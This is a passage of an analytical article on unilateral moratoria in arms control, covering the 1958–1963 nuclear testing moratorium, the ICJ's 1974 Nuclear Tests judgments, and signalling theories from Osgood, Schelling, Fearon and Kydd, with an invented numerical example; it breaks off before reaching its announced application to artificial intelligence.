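# Unilateral moratoria in arms control: nuclear testing, fissile material, and their use as a model for artificial intelligence

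## What a unilateral moratorium is and what it binds a state to

In arms control, a unilateral moratorium is a state's decision to suspend a military activity when no treaty in force requires it to. The best-known examples concern nuclear explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, or the P5). None of them has carried out an acknowledged nuclear explosion since 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature. States had conducted more than 2,000 tests by then and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

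The CTBT is not the legal basis for this restraint, because it has never entered into force. It takes effect only once 44 listed states, those with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, have all ratified it. So far 35 have, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a summary in the Russian daily Kommersant. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The restraint therefore rests mainly on national pledges. In November 2026, Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov asked nuclear-armed states to respect their "voluntary national moratoria" strictly, according to Comănescu (2026), *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*. The word "acknowledged" is needed because Donald Trump, who announced in 2025 that the United States would test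 again, accuses Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

### Pledges to stop, never to start, and to carry on

*Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, such as testing, producing or deploying a weapon. A unilateral declaration is a wider category, covering any public statement in which one state says what it will or will not do, without an agreement with others. A "unilateral initiative" is wider still, because it includes actions as well as words. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the term for steps to reduce or eliminate arsenals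 that do not necessarily demand anything in return.

A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces the fear of attack or cheating by making a state's conduct or intentions clearer. The term entered diplomatic language at the 1975 Helsinki conference, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022). Under the early European measures, 35 states exchanged information about their military activities, gave notice of them and let others observe them. None of this required a state to give up a weapon. A moratorium can also build confidence, but unlike advance notice of manoeuvres, it limits what a state does.

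Cleobury applies the word "moratorium" to rather different kinds of promise. A state that suspends nuclear testing pledges to stop something it was doing, so others can compare its conduct before and after. Russia's undertaking not to be the first to place weapons in outer space and China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first are pledges never to start. Nothing visible changes when a state makes such a pledge, and rivals find out whether it will hold only when the state has a strong reason to break it. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States pledged to continue a practice, that of maintaining human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. A breach would be a change inside a command system that outsiders do not see. By Cleobury's own definition, only the pledge to stop is a moratorium. The others are unilateral declarations, and evidence that testing moratoria work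 does not necessarily apply to them.

### What states give up

A nuclear test is an experiment in which weapon designers set off a device to learn whether a new or altered warhead works, how large its yield is and whether their calculations were right. The results stay useful for decades because designers check their computer models against them, so a state with a long record of tests loses the least by halting. The specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would do the same and gain a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

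Nuclear tests have purposes besides designing warheads. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, argued in November 2026 that earlier tests also showed which radios, vehicles and hospital equipment survived the blast and the electromagnetic pulse, and that nobody knows how modern electronics would fare. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) endorses his case. Luckey sells military electronics and so has an interest in the answer, but the gap he describes is a real drawback of not testing if simulation cannot fill it. Bidgood and Revill report that Soviet officials, in papers for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, outlined how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

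Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains a weapon's chain reaction. A state can make it only in large, expensive plants, which are reactors and reprocessing facilities for plutonium and enrichment facilities for uranium. Every warhead needs kilograms of it, so the largest number of warheads a state can build is its stock divided by the amount in each warhead. A moratorium on production fixes that limit but does not lower it. The material lasts for thousands of years, so a state with a large stock can stop production and still build more warheads, while a state with a small stock that stops at the same time accepts a permanently lower limit.

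### Five features of a pledge

Pledges can be compared by their scope, conditions and duration, by whether others can observe a breach, and by how long a reversal would take and how much it would cost.

A moratorium's scope defines which activities stop and where. In 1974 France gave up atmospheric tests but continued its weapons programme by testing underground. The most contentious question in testing moratoria is how small a nuclear yield counts as a test. The zero-yield standard prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A government that promises to refrain from "nuclear tests" without defining them could still conduct tiny experiments that a rival would count as violations.

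Many pledges depend on another state's restraint. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1985, he promised to continue beyond the first deadline if the United States also stopped. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, it said it would not test as long as the United States did not. Such a condition gives the rival a reason to hold back, but it also lets the rival decide whether the pledge lasts.

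Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was to run from 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986, and he renewed it several times. A state with a fixed-term moratorium must decide at each expiry whether to renew it, whereas an open-ended moratorium continues until the state ends it. Cleobury thinks that length itself adds value, because a state that has kept a moratorium for years has a record of keeping it.

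Whether others can observe a breach depends mostly on the activity. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles and gases. States look for these traces with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The organisation preparing for the CTBT's entry into force also runs a monitoring network. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 facilities were ready, but that inspectors could visit a suspected site only once the treaty was in force. Very small explosions are harder to detect, especially "decoupled" ones, which a state sets off in an underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the rock. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the American warhead stockpile, announced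 that American scientists had detonated chemical explosives beneath the Nevada desert on 30 September 2026 to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegations against China. Production of fissile material is even harder to judge from outside, and Cleobury points out that the same is true of secret preparations to resume testing.

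Reversing a moratorium can take days or years. A state that keeps its test site staffed and its tunnels open can resume testing soon after deciding to, while one that has closed its site must first rebuild it. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want other states to reciprocate to choose measures that are hard to undo and expensive enough to prove they are serious, which theorists call costly signalling. Cleobury judges that resuming nuclear tests would also do a state much more political damage than it once did, because most states now regard abstention as a norm.

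### When a public statement becomes law

Most of these pledges are only politically binding, so a state that breaks one damages its reputation but incurs no legal liability. Cleobury adds that most states, once politically bound, treat a moratorium as equivalent to a legal obligation. That is generous, since he also accepts that they can revoke it at any time.

Yet a public statement can legally bind a state without a signed agreement. The leading authority is a pair of judgments delivered on 20 December 1974 by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Australia and New Zealand had each sued France in May 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Australia asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful and to order France not to conduct them. France, which maintained that its tests violated no rule of international law, did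 not take part in the proceedings.

While the case was pending, French officials began to talk about ending atmospheric tests, and the ICJ (1974) reviewed their statements. On 8 June 1974 the President's office announced that France would be in a position to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later, France told New Zealand in a note that the summer's atmospheric tests would, "in the normal course of events", be the last. On 25 July the President told a press conference that he had made clear that this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

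None of this satisfied Australia, whose Attorney-General objected that a government that says it is moving its tests underground has not promised to hold no more in the atmosphere. The Court nevertheless found a binding promise. Under its test, a declaration binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound, even if no other state offers a concession, accepts the declaration or replies to it. The declaration can be spoken or written. The obligation rests on good faith, so other states may rely on the declaration and insist that the state keep to it. The Court held that France had given such an undertaking to the whole international community and had not reserved "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Since Australia now had what it had sought, the Court considered that the dispute had disappeared, and it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

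The principle is clearer than its application. The Court said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively, but then found a commitment to the world partly in a remark to journalists about what French ministers had known. *Word Made Law*, a scholarly comment on the judgments, suggests this was because the Court chose not to confront the question of legality, on which the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. If that is right, the finding owed a good deal to the awkwardness of the case. The Court was more cautious afterwards. In two 1986 judgments, one on American action against Nicaragua and one on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, it found nothing in the statements before it to suggest a legal undertaking.

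In 2006 the International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that codifies international law, condensed this material into ten Guiding Principles. Several repeat the Court's reasoning. Others settle points of practical importance for a moratorium:

- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind the state by virtue of their office. Other officials may do so within their own field if the state has authorised them.
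- A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope counts in favour of the narrower reading.
- The declaration obliges no other state, unless that state has clearly accepted an obligation.
- The author cannot revoke a legally binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration itself provides, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

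The Commission also tells lawyers to look at how other governments reacted. A declaration needs no reply to be binding, but replies are evidence of what it meant. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made statements about their nuclear weapons to reassure states that had none, and those states doubted that the statements were binding. The Commission remarks that the content of the statements supports their doubts.

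During the Commission's work, one view recorded at the United Nations was that states should be able to speak "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments". An earlier United Nations report on the same project says delegations also asked for room for manoeuvre in their political acts. The Principles show how a government can secure that room. It can call its moratorium voluntary, describe it as present policy, tie it to the conduct of others or reserve the right to review it. Each of these phrases makes it harder to argue that the state meant to bind itself, but also gives rivals reason to think the pledge may not last.

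### Drawbacks and advantages

Sceptics usually object that moratoria are non-binding, hard to verify and revocable. A state that has made no legal commitment can resume the activity when it likes, and a sudden resumption may leave its rivals worse off than if they had never trusted it. Verification is weak because no system has been negotiated, so other states must rely on their national technical means. The pledging state can make verification easier by offering evidence of compliance without an agreed inspection system, which Bidgood and Revill call demonstrative verification, but it then chooses what to show. Bidgood and Revill add that a rival need not reciprocate, and that governments have often dismissed such offers as propaganda.

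The claimed advantages are speed, flexibility and freedom from ratification. A leader can announce a halt and carry it out without years of talks. Two states with very different arsenals can each choose a step that suits its own forces, whereas a treaty needs terms that both accept. No legislature has to approve the halt. By contrast, Bill Clinton signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, and the treaty had still not taken effect thirty years later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The drawbacks also come from not needing anyone's consent, since a leader can generally end a moratorium without it too.

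## The first testing moratorium and its collapse, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from a 15-megaton American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public alarm about fallout made testing embarrassing for governments. In April 1958 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

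### Separate statements in place of an agreement

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had finished its most extensive series to date only days earlier, according to a history in the nuclear documents archive of ICAAD, an advocacy organisation. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the promise not to test came "in bold headlines", while the warning that Soviet tests might resume if the Americans went ahead with their imminent series came "in small type".

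A state that has just completed a test series gives up little by halting then, because it needs time to study the results and prepare the next series. The Americans knew this from their own planning. In August 1958 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed limiting an American halt to nine months. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the drawback was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next series was ready.

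The United States and Britain kept testing during the Soviet Union's six-month halt in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in late September. The halt did put pressure on Eisenhower, who agreed with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to let scientists study whether a test ban could be verified.

The scientists met in Geneva from 2 July to 21 August. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how the controlling body would decide to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

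The day after the Geneva Meeting of Experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), the United States could then extend the suspension year by year, but only if an inspection system was working and wider disarmament talks were making progress. He proposed to open negotiations by 31 October. In a note that the United Nations circulated, the Soviet government suggested limiting them to two or three weeks, but they went on until early 1962.

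All three powers hurried to finish tests before the talks began. The Americans then stopped before finishing their series, and the British stopped too, but the Soviet Union kept testing into November. On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests had released the United States from its offer. He nevertheless continued the suspension "for the time being" and asked the Soviet Union to do the same, which it did.

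Eisenhower's one-year offer ran until 31 October 1959. He extended it by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American warheads, according to Time. On 28 August 1959, the Soviet government had made a new promise not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

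On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire at the end of the year. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance, and that its weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. So from January 1960 the United States was promising only to give notice before testing, while the Soviet Union was still pledged not to test unless the West did. France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first device in 1960. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* mentions another French test in April 1961.

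### The argument over inspection

The Geneva negotiators spent most of this time on underground explosions, because small ones produce tremors like those of small earthquakes. In January 1959 the American government announced that new data showed seismic instruments would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Dulles warned that the Soviets would see this as "a breach of faith", and they refused to reopen the technical question. Burr and Montford report that the Americans were mistaken, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error.

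American critics of a ban also pointed to decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. One theory required a cavity of about a million cubic metres for a ten-kiloton explosion. Many officials doubted that anyone would dig such a hole, but they could not refute the physics.

The negotiators came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960. They planned to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend voluntarily while scientists worked on detection. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit failed. In July the Soviet government offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

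### The resumption of September 1961

By the summer of 1961 both governments were inclined to test, and each hoped the other would take the blame for going first. President John F. Kennedy told his National Security Council in early August that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. On 26 July Khrushchev had told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists needed tests for a 100-megaton bomb. He had told the scientists that the Americans might begin "and thereby help us", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

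Khrushchev decided that month to resume testing without delay. When he announced this at a Kremlin meeting, the weapon designer Andrei Sakharov was the only person who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security.

The Soviet news agency broadcast the decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the public had less than two days' warning before the first explosion on 1 September. Kennedy said in an address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that more than 40 tests followed within two months, mostly in the atmosphere. Fourteen had yields of about a megaton or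 more. Kennedy put the largest, on 30 October, at 58 megatons, while Burr and Montford give 50.

A test series like that requires advance preparation. The British Foreign Office concluded at once that the Russians "must have been making active preparations while still talking at Geneva", according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. American intelligence agencies also believed that contingency preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months, although they placed the decision to test in late July, according to the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961).

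The United States could respond quickly only with a small test. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. He wanted the first American explosion to exceed the 100 kilotons of the first Soviet test, but the Atomic Energy Commission could not prepare a large device in time, and the test on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. Kennedy took longer to resume atmospheric testing, because it required preparation and he was reluctant to do it. He authorised that series to begin on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series had begun.

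### Which parts of the pledge failed

Both sides had stopped nuclear explosions in every environment, so the Soviet pledge clearly did not allow the tests of September 1961. American acoustic sensors picked up the first one almost immediately. But Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, had told Kennedy in April that catching a low-yield test would be a "matter of luck". Some American officers accused the Soviet Union of testing secretly during the moratorium, but a panel of scientists Kennedy consulted could not establish whether it had.

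The terms on duration and conditions were weaker because the two governments never had the same ones. Once the American term had expired, Soviet planners had good reason to prepare for new tests, since an American president could start a test series whenever he chose to announce it. Eisenhower's promise to give notice did not help the United States, because the Soviet government had made no such promise.

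The moratorium's worst failure was that the Soviet Union could resume testing much faster than the United States. The Soviets began a full test series within weeks of deciding to end the halt, and the Americans needed months to match it. Kennedy argued in his 1962 address that the United States could not solve this by staying ready to test, because leading scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not remain on standby until another country broke its word. He was defending his decision to test in the atmosphere, but the first American test after the halt, which yielded only 2.6 kilotons, supports his point.

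Damage to a state's reputation was supposed to deter a breach. India had warned in July that any state that resumed testing would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences. *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* (Stevenson, 1961) shows that Kennedy's ambassador wanted to hold India to that statement. The Soviet government announced that it would resume testing just before neutral states met in Belgrade. According to the CIA estimate, it probably preferred to act before the conference could condemn a resumption, and hoped that fear of war would make neutral governments demand East-West negotiations. The outcome of the conference tended to bear out that hope, according to the estimate. The breach therefore damaged the Soviet Union's reputation with these governments less than someone who believed in the force of world opinion would have expected.

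### Exploitation or a lapsed promise

Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of using the talks to stop the West from testing while it secretly prepared its own tests. There is strong evidence of the preparation, but less that the moratorium was a trap from the start. The CIA thought that Soviet military demands for tests, especially for missile defence, had grown over time. It believed that until the summer Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing first. It attributed the timing of the Soviet resumption largely to the dispute over West Berlin. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) described Khrushchev as extremely worried that his chances of winning Western concessions there had shrunk.

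The moratorium also favored the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised Eisenhower in 1958 that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat complained that his country had conducted 70 tests and the United States more than a hundred; Burr and Montford put the American total closer to 200. Soviet designers could not narrow that gap while the moratorium lasted, so the Soviet Union had more to gain from ending it, whatever its leaders had intended in 1958.

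The Soviet Union broke its word by resuming tests, though by then the United States had withdrawn most of its own pledge. The argument that no pledge remained to be broken holds only for the American one, which Eisenhower had allowed to expire. The Soviet promise of August 1959 had no end date and was to lapse only if the "Western Powers" resumed testing, which neither the United States nor Britain had done. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, claimed in a statement to the United Nations that the West had never stopped testing, which makes sense only if France counts. Even then the wording is awkward, because France had suspended nothing and so could not "resume". Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the tests were a necessary response to Western threats, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*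 (1961). Such threats might excuse breaking a promise, but they would not mean it had lapsed. American officials still distrusted moratoria when Gorbachev announced his in 1985.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In his March 1962 address Kennedy said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But on 10 June 1963 he offered one in a speech at American University in Washington, declaring that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He added that this was no substitute for a treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an official's account of the events. He also announced that he, Macmillan and Khrushchev had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a comprehensive ban.

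On 2 July Khrushchev offered instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in those environments, on 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech. The treaty permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory, according to the summary *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

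The treaty's narrower scope made agreement possible. The United States could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty did not resolve the long-standing dispute over inspections for underground tests. In early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year and were privately prepared to accept five, while the Soviet government would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

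But scope and detectability cannot explain why agreement came in 1963, because the Soviet government had already refused American proposals for a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962. By 1963 circumstances had changed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two powers close to nuclear war and made both keener to agree. They had also tested more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962, which gave their laboratories plenty of data. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to take unilateral steps when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation, and the two powers were closer to that in 1963 than in 1958. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, and the American negotiator believed Khrushchev wanted a treaty to isolate it.

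It is hard to say how much Kennedy's pledge contributed. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and supporters of the psychologist Charles Osgood's theory of unilateral concessions have cited the episode as evidence. But the leaders had agreed to negotiate before Kennedy spoke. The pledge also required little sacrifice. According to the State Department memorandum, Kennedy made it partly because officials expected a new Soviet series in the atmosphere soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964. He hoped to stop the Soviet tests by giving up about a year of tests that his laboratories could not have carried out.

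The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three signatories, but France and China refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions that included continued testing, and both superpowers routinely tested underground. Some of these tests released radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders, possibly violating the treaty, but the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over the releases, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

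## How a pledge can change a rival's mind: theory and experiments since 1962

The year before Kennedy's pledge of June 1963, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, recommended unilateral steps of this kind in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his strategy graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state that follows it makes a series of small concessions, without waiting for an agreement, to persuade a rival that it wants the competition to end.

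Osgood took the idea from the arms race. He told a student disarmament group that every move in the cold war brought a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). Powers that responded so reliably to threats might also respond to restraint. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley making a similar point, that the arms race grew out of a series of unilateral acts rather than an agreement.

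The parallel is imperfect because a government endangers itself by ignoring a rival's new missile, but it can ignore a rival's restraint without loss and may even gain. Much of Osgood's advice is about making restraint harder to ignore.

### Osgood's rules

Under GRIT, a state announces each step in advance and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. If it stopped testing without explanation, its rival might assume that the laboratories were between test series. After announcing a step, the state carries it out on the stated date, whether or not the rival has promised anything.

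In the announcement, the state explicitly invites its rival to reciprocate in some form, but it takes its own step whatever the answer. Otherwise, the two sides would be back to ordinary bargaining, in which each waits for the other to concede. The state also persists for "a considerable time period" (rules from the book, reproduced in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987), even if the rival does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

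Osgood wanted the state to keep its ability to retaliate throughout, including any nuclear deterrent, and to base the risk of each new step on how far the rival had reciprocated. If the rival does not reciprocate, the state therefore keeps making small concessions without moving to larger ones. *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), by the arms control scholar Matthew Bunn, describes the right first step as small and reversible enough to leave the state secure, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

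Osgood also advised states to vary their steps, including some in trade, science or culture, and to keep the subject and timing of each secret until they announced it. Surprise makes a step harder to discount in advance, but Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss an initiative privately with the other side first, because a rival that learns of it from the newspapers is more likely to dismiss it as propaganda. Osgood's safeguard against that was sincerity, because he thought allies and enemies would soon see through a state that did not mean what it said.

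A testing moratorium does not fit these rules well. It is a single act sustained over time, and the state's disadvantage grows each month as its laboratories fall behind, whether or not the rival responds. The state can limit the risk by setting a short term and renewing it, but each expiry date then gives the rival a reason to wait before responding.

### Tit-for-tat and tacit arms control

A state playing tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies its rival's last move. The strategy is simple and punishes exploitation at once, but it cannot end a race that has already begun, because two racing states that copy each other will keep racing. If one of them makes a single conciliatory move and then returns to copying, it will copy the rival's earlier hostility just as the rival copies its conciliation, and the two will go on taking turns exploiting each other. A state following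 GRIT would still be holding back when the rival reciprocated, so both would be showing restraint at the same time.

GRIT also tolerates mistakes better than tit-for-tat does. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists several sources of error between rivals, including deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence and leaders' incomplete control over their own side. Under tit-for-tat, one earthquake that analysts mistook for an explosion could start a cycle of retaliation. But GRIT's patience also lets a hostile rival take advantage of it for longer.

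In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) explained restraint without relying on goodwill. The first testing moratorium was still holding then, and he was struck that it had come about without detailed negotiations or a signed document. Each side gave up improvements to its weapons, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. Schelling considered the prospect of such a response the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, including a ratified treaty. A state could therefore make "a proposal embodied in unilateral action" and maintain its restraint as long as its rival matched it.

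Osgood hoped that restraint would change a rival's opinion of the state that showed it. Schelling thought it was enough for the rival to see that matching the restraint served its own interest. He even thought that pretending to trust each other could keep two governments from understanding what they had in common. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had kept the peace by exchanging hostages.

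In Schelling's account, the terms of a pledge are unwritten, so the rival has to work out from the state's conduct where the limit lies and what it would have to do in return. Schelling therefore favoured limits based on a difference of kind, such as that between land and water. He expected a halt to all tests to last longer than one confined to certain yields, altitudes or places, because two states choosing such details separately would be unlikely to choose the same ones. Kennedy's 1963 pledge covered only atmospheric tests, but the line between atmospheric and underground testing was obvious.

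Schelling thought it was too early to say that the moratorium would not last. It collapsed about a year later. This is consistent with his theory, since each government had come to expect the other to resume, so the sanction against testing had gone. But the collapse also shows that such an arrangement guarantees little when expectations change. Most cases are less purely tacit than his. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) points out that states rarely rely on conduct or formal talks alone, and Kennedy announced his halt together with negotiations in Moscow.

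### What makes a pledge believable

A rival has to consider that a hostile state might make the same promise as a peaceful one. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make a statement more credible. One is to sink costs, which means paying in advance, as a government does when it mobilises troops. The other is to tie one's hands, which means arranging to suffer for breaking one's word, chiefly because the public at home would punish the leader for it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

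A government sinks a cost when it fills in its test tunnels, and ties its hands when it promises its voters never to test again. Closing a test site does both, because it costs money now and makes resuming tests slower and more embarrassing. Tying hands works less well for a government that controls its press and faces no elections, because fewer people at home can punish it for breaking its promise.

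The sacrifice in a pledge reassures a rival only if a hostile state would be less willing to make it than a peaceful one. A halt to testing may meet this condition, because a state that wants superior weapons loses more by it than one that only wants to keep its deterrent. But the halt has to interrupt tests that the state would otherwise have carried out. The Soviet halt of March 1958 and Kennedy's pledge interrupted few such tests, if any, so neither involved enough sacrifice to reveal much about the state's intentions.

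Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned this condition into a model, which he developed further in a 2005 book. Each of two states is either peaceful or hostile and knows only its own type. A peaceful state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while a hostile one prefers to exploit. They choose twice whether to cooperate, usually for smaller stakes the first time. If the first stakes are very low, a hostile state may cooperate too, so that it can exploit the other when more is at risk. If they are very high, even a peaceful state is afraid to cooperate. In a range between these, only peaceful states cooperate, and they recognise each other by doing so.

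Kydd argued that this range always exists, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Peaceful and hostile states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating, so a peaceful state is always willing to risk somewhat more. The first step has to be smaller when distrust is deeper.

Kydd's model helps reconcile two pieces of advice to governments that seem to conflict. Osgood's followers recommend steps that a state can reverse, while Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to undo. An easily reversed step protects the state that takes it, but that also makes it safe for a hostile state to take. Kydd's answer is to match the size of the step to the level of distrust, so a government needs to know roughly how much its rival distrusts it.

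### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A state scores 3 if both sides hold back, -4 if it holds back while its rival races, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, and 0 if both race. An untrustworthy rival always races. A trustworthy rival holds back if it considers the state trustworthy, and the example assumes it does. The two choose at the same time, and the state believes its rival is trustworthy with probability t.

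If the state holds back, its expected payoff is 3t - 4(1 - t), or 7t - 4. If it races, its expected payoff is 2t. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 7t - 4 ≥ 2t, or when t is at least 0.8.

Suppose t is 0.4 before the rival makes a pledge. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy and 60 would not. If 90 per cent of the trustworthy rivals and 70 per cent of the others would make the pledge, 36 trustworthy and 42 untrustworthy rivals make it. If the pledge is demanding enough to deter all but 10 per cent of the untrustworthy rivals, only six of them make it.

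| Pledge | Trustworthy rivals making it | Untrustworthy rivals making it | t after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 36 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 36/78 = 0.46 |
| Costly | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36/42 = 0.86 |

After the cheap pledge, the state still does better by racing. The costly pledge raises t to 0.86, which makes restraint slightly better: the state can expect 2.0 from holding back and 1.7 from racing, though it still runs a one-in-seven risk of exploitation. To raise t from 0.4 to 0.8, a pledge must be at least six times as likely to come from a trustworthy rival as from an untrustworthy one. A more distrustful state would need a higher ratio. If t had started at 0.1, the same costly pledge would have raised it only to 0.5. Repeating the cheap pledge would not help much either, since a rival willing to bluff once would probably do so again.

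The size of the possible loss matters as much as trust does. If the state could detect a breach early and respond quickly, so that it lost 1 instead of 4 when exploited, restraint would be worthwhile from t = 0.5. Osgood's rules about taking small steps and keeping the ability to retaliate have the same effect, because they limit the loss from a mistaken concession. The United States lacked that protection in 1961 because it could not respond quickly.

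### Tests in the laboratory

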